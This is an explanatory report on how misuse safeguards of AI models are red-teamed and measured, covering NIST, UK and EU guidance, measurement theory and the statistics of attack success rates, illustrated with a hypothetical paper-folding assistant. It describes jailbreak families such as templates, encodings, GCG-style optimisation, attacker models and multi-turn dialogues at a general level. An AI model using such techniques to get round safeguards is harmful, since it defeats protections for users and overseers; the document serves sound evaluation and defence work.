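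In an appendix on cyber-attacks, NIST shows how a developer might estimate marginal risk. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm grows in proportion, the marginal risk is 0.25 times the original level. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because the extra targets may be harder to break into or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers. The calculation also leaves out safeguards. An attack success rate could help estimate how often they would stop the attacker, but NIST gives no formula for including it.

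Before training a model, developers should write "threat profiles". Each identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. A threat profile therefore covers more than the threat model of a typical red-team test, which often ends when the attacker receives a reply.

### The seven objectives

NIST groups its advice under seven objectives. The right-hand column applies them to the paper-folding assistant.

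| Objective | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | List who might want folding guides, which steps they need help with and where else they could get it. |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Decide in advance which safeguards the model will need and what to do if they prove inadequate. |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Stop thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards. |
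| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test whether the model can write working guides and whether attackers can obtain them. |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards, test again, and delay or restrict the release if too much risk remains. |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Look for misuse after release and reward researchers who report weaknesses. |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish the test methods and results, leaving out details that would help attackers. |

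Automated red-teaming mostly serves Objectives 4 and 5. It can also serve Objective 6, where NIST recommends periodic checks, including red-teaming, of the systems that detect misuse.

### Measuring capability

NIST divides Objective 4 into two practices, one for measuring what the model can do and one for testing its safeguards. This helps testers distinguish a model that refuses to help from one that can't.

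To assess whether a model has a dangerous ability, NIST suggests starting with automated or other inexpensive tests, which can indicate that the model lacks it. If the results are unclear or worrying, developers should move on to more expensive and precise tests. For example, a model that cannot name the basic origami folds probably cannot explain how to make a paper dragon. If it can name them all, its instructions might still go wrong at step 30, and someone would have to follow them to find out.

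It is reassuring when a model fails an easy capability test, because the dangerous task is harder. This reasoning does not apply to safeguards, because a filter that stops a cheap automated attacker may not stop a skilful one.

NIST, like the Network, wants evaluators to bring out the model's best performance in capability testing. When interpreting the results, evaluators should allow for any effort a real attacker could make beyond their own.

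NIST also recommends comparing test results with real-world outcomes for "proxy models", which are models with similar capabilities that are already in use. If an older folding assistant had the same success rate in the same test, and its developer later looked properly for misuse and found almost none, that would be some reassurance about the new assistant.

### Red-teaming the safeguards

Much of NIST's advice on red-teaming is about making the red team a fair substitute for the attacker. Developers should compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team falls short, they can compensate by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. Attackers may learn more after release, for example from a forum post on how to get round the folding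 filter, so NIST also asks developers to consider what might become public about getting round the safeguards.

A red team often cannot attempt the real harm, so NIST allows a proxy task if it is at least as easy as the real one, including any difficulty that the safeguards add. If the team fails at the proxy, it would presumably fail at the real task too. This condition is hard for a set of base prompts to meet, because a filter may catch a crude request that announces its criminal purpose more easily than the discreet wording a real attacker would choose. The proxy would then be harder than the real task, and a low success rate would be weak evidence that the model resists misuse.

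Developers should also consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a finished product. Suppose the unprotected folding model produces working guides for 80 of the 100 figures, and the protected assistant still produces 24 of them. The safeguards have then blocked 56 of the 80, or 70%.

In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, asked for stronger advice on red-teaming (CDT, 2024). It wanted red teams to include subject experts, learn common ways of bypassing safeguards and work in realistic conditions, and it requested guidance on how robust the measurements are. CDT (2025) called the second draft a marked improvement but wanted developers to include independent experts in their red teams, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome. NIST already lists independence from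 the developer as one factor in choosing a team. CDT's argument seems to apply equally to automated tests, since the same developer may build the attack generator, choose the grader and own the system under test.

### What a test task can show

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, mentions a new appendix on measuring misuse risk. That appendix, Appendix C, classifies test tasks by five characteristics. The last column shows where the paper-folding test fits in NIST's categories.

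| Characteristic | NIST's categories | Paper-folding test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions and answers, with or without tools; a computer system; interaction with people; the physical world; a simulation | Questions and answers |
| Grading | A known correct answer; a rubric (written scoring rules); an effect on the environment | A rubric, applied by a language model |
| Model's involvement | The AI system works alone; a person uses it as an assistant | The system works alone, as nobody uses the guide |
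| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or to people | Mostly relative |
| Relationship to misuse | Close match; safe proxy; subtask; task needing similar capabilities; simpler task | Subtask |

The grading method affects what counts as a success. Under NIST's rubric option, an expert judges whether a reply is correct or would be useful to a malicious actor in a realistic setting. An AI system can apply the rubric instead, but NIST cautions that "automated grading can introduce further error".

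Obtaining a guide is only one step towards making the figure. NIST notes that when a model performs poorly on a subtask, this can be a strong sign that it will do badly at the whole task. A low success rate could therefore be reassuring if the attack and grading were sound and the attacker needed the guide. A high rate is harder to interpret because a novice might still fail to follow the instructions.

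To find out how much a model would help people misuse it, testers would need an uplift study with human participants. When a task does not divide neatly into human and AI parts, NIST considers testing people and the AI together the only way to get a directly meaningful indicator of performance. Uplift studies cost far more than automated tests, especially if they involve laboratory work.

Some tests are realistic enough to support a conclusion about actual impact, while others only allow comparisons. NIST's example of the second kind is the "capture the flag" contest, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find hidden text. These contests are simpler than real break-ins, so a model's score does not show how many real systems it could enter. But if a new model does worse than existing ones, NIST would count that as some evidence that it is not much more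 dangerous than they are. A developer could similarly use the folding test to compare two versions of a filter without estimating how many guides real users will obtain.

### Using the results

Under NIST's Objective 5, developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, and then estimate the "residual risk" with safeguards in place. If they add safeguards in response to a test, NIST suggests considering another round of red-teaming. If the residual risk is still too high, they should decide whether to change or delay the release. They could also make the system available to fewer people or take more time to get a reliable estimate.

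NIST also recommends considering a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after a model's release. A developer willing to accept folding guides for 10% of figures in real use might require a rate below 5% in the test. NIST does not specify the margin's size but advises a larger one for more severe or less certain risks. An attack success rate from an unchecked grader is uncertain in this sense, but a sensible margin is difficult to choose without some idea of how often the grader is wrong.

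### NIST's reservations and the status of the draft

NIST describes methods for managing misuse risk as "nascent" and lists several problems that affect red-teaming. Organisations may lack the time, resources or specialist knowledge of a real attacker, and a realistic attempt at misuse could be dangerous or unethical. Results may not carry over to real situations or even to a similar-looking task. Few techniques exist for evaluating whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions, and many safeguards are brittle. For example, models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request.

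Given these admissions, the results of a test that follows the draft need careful interpretation, because a developer could carry out every recommended step and still have an unrepresentative red team or a result that does not generalise. NIST also says that its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

AI 800-1 is still a draft, as far as public records show. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records nothing after the consultation closed on 15 March 2025. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists "Draft NIST AI 800-1" among the sources for planned NIST guidance on securing AI systems. The draft cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its mandate, but President Trump revoked that order five days after NIST released the draft. NIST's AI centre has since changed its name, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines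 AI Incident-Response Road Map* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The UK's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises a five-step process for developers. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template to help developers follow the process. To illustrate the steps, suppose the developer of the paper-folding assistant adds a filter that reads every request and reply and blocks folding instructions.

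In this process, developers first state what the safeguards must achieve. The Institute suggests turning rules for users into requirements for safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyber-attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. Developers should also specify the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions they make. For the folding filter, the requirement might be: "Safeguards must prevent anonymous users from obtaining a working guide, assuming that they give up after five attempts at each figure."

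Read literally, this requirement allows no failures, and no finite test could show that the filter meets it. The developer would need to add a limit, such as working guides for at most 5% of figures. "The assistant has a filter" would be inadequate because it describes the safeguard rather than what it must achieve. "The success rate on our benchmark is below 5%" would also be inadequate because it covers only one set of prompts and omits the attacker.

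In the second step, the developer lists the planned safeguards. The Institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access from obtaining harmful behaviour, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time. The folding filter is a system safeguard. Suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger it would be an access safeguard, and updating it as new disguises appear would be a maintenance safeguard. Testers need this list to interpret their results. If they switch off account suspensions so that an attack generator can run for longer, they are testing only the filter.

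Next, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The Institute's examples include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated robustness evaluation using AI. Third parties should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer collects. A fixed dataset could show whether the folding filter recognises ordinary requests, but its prompts would not adapt to the filter as a persistent attacker would. A red team or an attack generator could provide evidence about adaptive attacks.

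*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, also recommends that developers report how often safeguards wrongly block harmless requests, how easily attackers can bypass them and how the model performs once they do. Developers would assess each major way of offering the model separately. For the folding assistant, this would reveal a filter that blocks every mention of paper, or a second version of the product that has no filter.

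Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the requirement. Suppose the limit is 5% and the attack generator, given five attempts per figure, obtains guides for 2 of 100 randomly chosen figures. The observed rate is well below the limit, but a filter with a true rate of exactly 5% would do at least this well in about 12% of such tests. The grader may also have missed some working guides, or the generator may be weaker than the users described in the requirement. Testing another 900 figures would reduce sampling error but would not correct a bad grader or a weak generator.

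The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because attackers develop new ways around safeguards. The folding developer might test the filter every three months and whenever someone publishes a new attack method. Each round should include new attacks, in case engineers have only blocked the old ones.

Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. The Institute sees value in asking third parties to criticise this justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, gives a complete argument of this kind for a hypothetical developer. For the folding filter, the justification would have to explain why success against one attack generator is evidence of how the filter would perform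 against anonymous users.

### European and international standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers the testing of mitigations. Developers who sign its Safety and Security chapter commit to safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking (using prompts to get round safeguards) and fine-tuning attacks (removing safeguards through further training). They must also use model evaluations to assess how effective the mitigations are. The Code requires these evaluations to have internal and external validity, so a signatory that relies on an attack success rate would arguably have to defend its grader and attack generator too. This is my reading of general requirements, which don't set out a specific procedure for checking either tool.

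ISO/IEC is preparing a technical specification on AI red-teaming, which will have a lower status than a full international standard and does not appear to be out yet. The project, *Artificial intelligence* (42119-7), will offer guidance on planning and carrying out red-team assessments, in line with an existing series of software-testing standards. The *Artificial intelligence* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives April 2025 as the start date and lists the document as an approved work item, an early stage of development. ISO (2025) has already published another part of the 42119 series, which applies the general software-testing standards to AI.

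Another part, 42119-8, may be more useful for interpreting success rates. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* page describes it as covering how to assess the quality of systems that generate text from prompts, with red-teaming among the methods. It will also include ways to analyse and interpret results. A working group has prepared a draft, but this part is also still an approved work item.

### The gap between the two sets of guidance

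NIST's guidance on red-teaming safeguards assumes the attackers are people. It recommends diverse perspectives, incentives to succeed and protection from legal liability, none of which an attack generator needs. It does not discuss the possibility that a generator repeats one trick or learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. NIST asks developers to choose a performance metric for the red team but does not explain how to check that the metric is accurate.

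Besides the warning about automated grading, NIST asks developers elsewhere in AI 800-1 to document capability evaluations, including any "evaluator models", in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The appendix on chemical and biological risks recommends checking, where possible, whether experts' grades match success rates in uplift studies. It also acknowledges that different grading methods can give different results for the same evaluation. Developers can use several methods, record the differences and err on the side of caution when results conflict. NIST wrote this guidance for tests of capability, though testers could apply all of it to attack success rates. The guidance does not specify how many replies to check by hand or how much grading error is acceptable.

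The UK Institute's summary accepts automated evaluation as evidence and refers readers to the full paper for best practices. Guidance on automated evaluation covers checking graders in more detail, but the International Network's guidance excludes red-teaming and NIST AI 800-2 concentrates on capability.

Testers can check graders by following the Network's recommendation to compare automated marks with human judgements. Attack generators are harder to validate, because capability tests have no attacker and so offer no equivalent check. The closest guidance is NIST's advice to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. Testers could apply this by giving skilled people the same base prompts and number of attempts as the generator, then checking whether they succeed where it failed.

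## Measurement theory and the attack success rate

NIST and the International Network want testers to define what they measure before they begin. That is hard for a construct such as misuse resistance, which people understand in different ways. Social scientists have long had the same trouble with ideology, democracy and media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of generative AI should borrow from measurement theory, the methods social scientists use for such concepts.

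### From a concept to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from Adcock and Collier (2001). The background concept is the broad set of meanings people attach to a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which specifies what evaluators would have to observe and how to combine those observations. The measurement instruments are the tools, such as graders, written instructions and counting rules. The measurements are the numbers these instruments produce. Each level leads to the next through a separate process.

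| Level | Paper-folding assistant | Next process |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Resists misuse", which could mean refusing requests, giving useless answers or catching suspicious accounts | Systematisation: choose one meaning and define it |
| Systematised concept | The share of origami figures for which an anonymous user with five attempts obtains a guide that produces the figure | Operationalisation: build tools that match the definition |
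| Measurement instruments | A language-model grader, its instructions, and the rule that one success in five attempts is enough | Application: use the tools on the assistant's 500 replies |
| Measurements | 60 successful replies, covering 24 of 100 figures | Interrogation: check whether the tools and numbers are valid |

Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. A critic who says that a guide missing only the last fold is nearly as bad as a complete one is raising a conceptual disagreement, which no improvement to the grader will settle. If an engineer finds that the grader accepts guides for the wrong figure, the problem is operational, and the definition can stay as it is. Wallach and colleagues also expect the separation to bring in people from outside machine learning. An expert on weapons or fraud can dispute a written definition of harmful help much more easily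 than a grader's code.

AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Wallach and colleagues cite two stereotyping benchmarks whose crowdworkers received only a high-level definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a social group was a stereotype. The people who rated attacks for Ganguli and colleagues had no definition of "harmful", which may partly explain why they disagreed so often.

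Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of data as a separate step, in which evaluators specify a population and then decide how to sample from it. For a chatbot, the population might be its replies in typical use or in adversarial use, and the same instruments can give very different numbers for the two. Sampling is particularly difficult before a system's release, because evaluators can't simply replay conversations from an older system when what people type depends on the system's last reply. They can simulate users instead, but then they need to show that the simulation resembles the population. An attack generator is in effect a simulated attacker, so its developers also need to show that it resembles the attackers it stands in for.

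For the interrogation step, Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, which evaluators can apply to the definition as well as to the tools. Three of them add something to the kinds that testers usually consider:

- Discriminant validity means that the results do not closely follow measures of something else. If the attack success rate rises and falls with the length of the assistant's replies, the grader may be rewarding length.
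- Hypothesis validity means that the results confirm what people already know. A version of the assistant without any safeguards should have a higher success rate than the protected one.
- Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring, such as a developer blocking every question about paper to lower the rate.

Wallach and colleagues argue that comparing a tool with a labelled dataset covers only a single, very narrow kind of validity, though some evaluators think it is enough. In red-teaming, this usually means checking the grader against human marks, which would not reveal that the definition is poor or that the prompts come from the wrong population. They set no threshold for "sufficiently valid" and advise only that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence.

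### How the claim determines the evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues build on this work but start from the claim that someone wants to make. The object of a claim is either a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. If the test measured something other than that object, the evaluator has to justify drawing conclusions about the object from what the test did measure. A developer might base three claims on the folding test's 24%, each needing more justification than the last.

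| Claim | Object of the claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "This generator obtains guides for about 24% of origami figures in five attempts." | The criterion that the test measured | Content and external validity |
| "Anonymous users will obtain guides for about a quarter of the figures they want." | A different criterion | Also criterion validity, e.g. proof that the test predicts what real users obtain |
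| "The assistant resists misuse." | A construct | All of these, plus construct validity in particular |

The short list of evidence in the first row suits GPQA, the main example used by Salaudeen and colleagues, which is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. These questions have an answer key, so accuracy on them is close to a direct measurement. Red-teaming has no answer key, so the testers directly observe only that a grader marked replies as successes for 24 figures. Even the modest claim in the first row assumes that the grader was right.

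Psychologists support claims about constructs with a "nomological network", a map of how constructs relate to each other and to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI still lacks an explicit map of this kind. A map for misuse resistance would have to show how refusals, the model's skill, account monitoring and actual incidents are related. Without one, it is hard to say which other results a low attack success rate should agree with.

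Wallach and colleagues work from the concept to the number, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues also allow starting with an existing number and looking for a claim it can support. This suits readers of someone else's red-team report, who cannot rerun the test but can narrow the conclusion. Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend adjusting the burden of proof to the potential harm, so a claim about medical triage needs much stronger evidence than one about puzzle games.

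### The attack success rate as an estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the four-level framework, apply it to attack success rates, beginning with a comparison from medicine. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. This is a true description of those patients, but claiming that the new treatment would do better among patients in general requires an inference from the sample to the population. Calling it superior also requires a judgement about whether three-year survival is the right thing to compare, given side effects and cost.

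Getting from "attack T had a success rate of 65% and attack C had 40%" to "attack T is better" takes the same steps. The two rates are estimates, and the quantities that matter are the estimands, the true values in the wider population that the estimates are meant to approximate. For red-teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues define the population through a "probabilistic threat model" with three components.

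| Component | Meaning | Paper-folding test | What testers have in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion, s | An ideal judge that gives each reply a 1 or a 0 for a given base prompt | Whether the guide would really produce the figure | A fallible grader, J |
| Goal distribution, 𝒟 | How likely an attacker is to have each goal | How often attackers want a crane, a frog and so on | A finite set of base prompts, D |
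| Conditions, C | The attacker's constraints, resources and information | An anonymous account, no knowledge of the safeguards, five attempts | A test protocol |

Ordinary threat models tend to leave out the goal distribution, which can change the attack success rate considerably. The 24% in the folding test gives all 100 figures equal weight. If half the attackers wanted a paper crane, the crane were among the 24 figures that the assistant gave away, and the other attackers were spread evenly over the remaining 99 figures, the rate for this population would be about 62% (50% for the crane, plus half of 23/99 for the rest).

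A counting rule completes the definition. If the attacker gets one reply per goal, the estimand is

P(s = 1 for the reply), for a base prompt drawn from 𝒟

and if the attacker gets K replies, it is

P(s = 1 for at least one of K replies), for a base prompt drawn from 𝒟

Chouldechova and colleagues call such a quantity an attack success probability. They give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing. For example, it would make little sense to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately reflects its own estimand. It can fail because the base prompts misrepresent the goals, or because the grader departs from the success criterion, especially if it makes different mistakes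 on different systems. Confidence intervals don't help with either condition, because they describe only the chance variation in a sample.

Testers who use red-teaming only to show that an attack can succeed don't have to define a population or choose a counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues value such work for uncovering problems that nobody had thought of. Their conditions apply once people turn the examples into a rate and compare it with another rate.

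### Different quantities with the same name

Conceptual coherence fails easily because researchers use "attack success rate" for several estimands. Besides the number of attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues identify two differences among these. Testers may develop an attack on the same base prompts used for the final score, or on separate ones. They may also allow a different attack for each goal, or require one "universal" attack that works for all of them.

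Suppose the five versions of each request in the folding test came from five fixed templates, which succeeded on 11, 9, 16, 13 and 11 of the 100 figures. An attacker who can try every template gets guides for 24 figures, a rate of 24%. An attacker who has to use the same template for every figure gets 16% at best. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for both kinds of rate. The 16% is probably a little too high, because testers pick the best template after seeing the results.

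Comparisons between subjects have a similar weakness. If the success rate is 40% for paper animals and 10% for paper boxes, the assistant may guard boxes better, or the testers may have written easier prompts about animals. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice-level test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison is reasonable if both sets of prompts are samples of what users really ask. It then shows which subject's harmful requests the assistant complies with more often in practice, but not which subject is inherently harder to protect.

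### How the number of attempts changes the rate

The effect of the counting rule follows from elementary probability. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given base prompt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that K of them all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 0.01), the chance that all 392 attempts fail (K = 392) is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%.

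Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings with their own attack, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. They collected only one reply per prompt with the older attack. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so the gap between them does not show which attack is better.

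Base prompts differ in how easily they succeed, so the rate for a whole test depends on how the chances are spread. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the overall rate as an average over prompts. If f(p) describes how common each value of p is, then

rate for K attempts = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^K f(p) dp

Testers calculate the chance of complete failure for each prompt, average these chances, and subtract the result from 1. They cannot average p first and then apply the formula.

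Two hypothetical folding assistants show why. Assistant A has a 1% chance of giving out a guide on each attempt, for each of the 100 figures. Assistant B has a 10% chance for ten of the figures and a 0% chance for the other 90. Averaged over the 100 figures, the chance per attempt is 1% for both.

| Attempts per figure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
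| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 10.0% |

A test with one attempt per figure cannot distinguish the assistants, and one with five barely can. With 392 attempts per figure, attacks on A succeed for nearly every figure, while attacks on B stopped gaining new successes much earlier because they had already succeeded for every figure they could. For a given average chance of success per attempt, the best-of-K rate is highest when all prompts have the same chance, because uneven chances waste more attempts on prompts that have already succeeded or never will. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they re-ran an attack at higher temperatures, which hardly changed the average chance of success for most settings but gave more prompts a small chance.

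Real data lie between A and B. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. For each prompt, the chance that no attempt had yet succeeded fell exponentially as attempts accumulated, as the formula predicts. But for most models, the overall success rate approached 100% much more slowly, because attacks using a few of the prompts very rarely succeeded. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, on which every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

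A tester who can make only 100 attempts per prompt may want to know how often an attacker would succeed with 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each prompt's chance of success on a single attempt. For large numbers of attempts N, the share of prompts for which no attempt has succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is small when many prompts have a chance close to zero.

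For example, suppose that 60% of figures succeed within 100 attempts and that a is 0.5. The share that had not succeeded after 1,000 attempts would be about 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.5, or 13%, so the success rate would be 87%. If every figure had the same chance of success on each attempt, the rate would be 99.99%. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. They warn that the fitted values apply only to one set of prompts and one combination of attacker, target and grader.

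Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. A claim that one attack is stronger, or one system safer, may therefore hold only for a particular number of attempts.

All these calculations assume that each attempt at a prompt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. A person who learns from each refusal would succeed more often than calculated, and one whose account the developer suspends after ten refusals would succeed less often.

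The formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. Suppose an assistant never gives out a folding guide, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes. The reported rate would be about 1% with one attempt per figure, but 98% with 392 attempts if the mistakes are independent. Testers who allow many attempts therefore need a grader with an extremely low false-positive rate, or a person who checks the replies it marks as successes.

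### Shared benchmarks

One objection is that this theory is unnecessary if everyone uses the same test, because with identical prompts, attacks, graders and counting rules, any difference in the results should come from the systems. Shared benchmarks have been useful elsewhere in AI. Salaudeen and colleagues note that these benchmarks gave universities and companies a common way to measure progress, and that training methods that did better on several benchmarks also tended to do better on new tasks.

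The best current example for misuse is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. It tested eight models with 264 plain prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and then with disguised versions of the same prompts. It graded both sets of replies in the same way and calculated a "resilience gap", the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

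This design removes most of the incoherence described above, because it applies the same goals and counting rule to every system. The baseline is also an improvement, because subtracting it cancels much of the error if the grader wrongly flags a similar share of safe replies in both conditions.

It does not disappear if the grader's mistakes depend on the attack or the system. Maple and colleagues report that their language-model graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, and that they had to exclude one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a grading limitation. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, so they seemed safer under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised prompts, and the behaviour of the graders. Grading errors alone could produce a negative gap. For example,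 if a model gave no unsafe replies, but the grader wrongly flagged 8% of its replies to plain prompts and only 3% of its terser replies to disguised ones, the gap would be minus 5 points.

Even when a benchmark applies the same grader to every model, the ranking can depend on which grader it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for one attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%, reversing their order.

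The relevance of the prompts is a separate problem. In *ECBD*, a framework for designing benchmarks, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that people can judge a benchmark only against its intended use. They want designers to describe each choice, justify it and support it with evidence. When they examined three well-known language benchmarks, they found many choices with no justification or validation. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker sends only one message. That is a sensible limit for a first version, but it makes the result weak evidence about attackers who persist through a long conversation. The benchmark also uses the same number of prompts for each hazard, which makes hazards easier to compare, but real attackers are unlikely to divide their interest so evenly.

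Chouldechova and colleagues point out that contamination can also make an old and a new model's scores incomparable, even when the procedure is the same. MLCommons keeps its attacks private partly to reduce this risk, and it lets authorised auditors examine the evidence.

Identical procedures are not strictly necessary either. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where evaluators need one definition but different tools for English and French. A test of the folding assistant in Japanese would need its own prompts and disguises, and probably its own grader. Its attack success rate could still be comparable with the English one, as long as both tests used the same success criterion, equivalent goals and the same number of attempts, and the testers had checked each grader in its own language.

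## Comparative experiments on attack generation

Two teams can test the same assistant with the same goals, grader and number of attempts and still report very different attack success rates if one has a better attack generator. A low rate may mean that the assistant resists attack well or that the attacks were poor. Telling these apart requires evidence about the generator, most of which comes from experiments that compare generators, sets of prompts or numbers of attempts.

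### Families of attack generator

Researchers usually classify attacks by technique. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which describes a draft of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, divides them into templates, encodings and optimisation. Templates wrap standard text around the base prompt, encodings rewrite it in another language or notation, and optimisation uses computation to search for wording that works. For measurement, the technique matters less than what a generator learns during the test, what access it needs and how many tries it gets.

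| Family | Feedback it uses | Access it needs | Usual number of tries | Adapts to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | None | Ordinary chat | One per prompt or template | No |
| Repeated sampling | The grader's mark on each reply | Ordinary chat | Tens to thousands per goal | No |
| Optimisation | Numerical scores, often from inside a model | Often the model's weights or word probabilities | Often hundreds of steps per goal | Yes, to the model it works on |
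| Attacker model that revises its requests | The target's replies, often with a score | Ordinary chat | Often tens per goal | Yes |
| Diversity-seeking search | Success, plus how far each attack differs from earlier ones | Ordinary chat | One large budget for the whole test | Yes |
| Multi-turn dialogue | Earlier replies in the conversation | Ordinary chat | Several messages per try | Only if the dialogue is live |

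Testers' access to the model has to match the threat model. Some optimisation methods read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but an anonymous user of the paper-folding assistant could not read them. Testers can optimise on a public model instead, but a low success rate may then show only that the disguises did not transfer to the assistant. If the developer has published the weights, attackers can optimise on the model itself, so a test that leaves this out is too easy to pass.

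Testers also have to count the attempts a generator makes while developing an attack. Suppose an attacker model sends an assistant 20 versions of a request for a paper crane, rewriting it after each refusal, and the testers grade only the last reply. They might record one attempt even though the assistant received 20, four times as many as the threat model allows.

Diversity-seeking search addresses a problem that Perez and colleagues had, in which their generator converged on one kind of question. It rewards an attack for differing from earlier ones as well as for succeeding. Some versions keep a grid of topics and styles and look for a successful attack in every cell. The method is a good way to find flaws, but the search determines how common each kind of attack is, so its success rate does not describe any population of real attackers.

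A multi-turn generator spreads its request over several messages. It can respond to the target's replies in a live dialogue, but in a scripted dialogue all its messages are written in advance, so the test is a fixed prompt set with longer prompts.

A language model's own safety training can hinder it from writing attacks. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MultiBreak* that models often refused to write attacks when they saw the harmful goal, or wrote something unrelated to it. In an experiment with the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 2% with ordinary prompting and 25% after fine-tuning on successful attacks. A tester who had tried only prompting could easily have attributed the low rate to the target model's resistance when it was due to the generator's reluctance to write attacks.

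### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Huang and colleagues compared a score of 0.89, based on the best of 392 replies, with a score of 0.31, based on a single reply. The lower score was for GCG, an older optimisation attack. GCG had run for 500 steps on each prompt and produced a series of disguises, but Huang and colleagues used only the last one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have scored GCG on the best of 392 disguises from that series.

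Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the newer attack, which varies the settings that control how a model chooses its words, to measure how much of its success came from the extra tries. They used the same 100 base prompts and two of the same models, the 7B and 13B chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, but collected 49 replies at each setting instead of eight to separate the effect of a setting from the effect of repetition.

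On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The success rate for the best of 49 replies was higher, and rose as the settings made replies more varied. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that varied replies helped because the attacker could keep the best of many, not because the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. The 7B model fits this explanation less well because its single-reply rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

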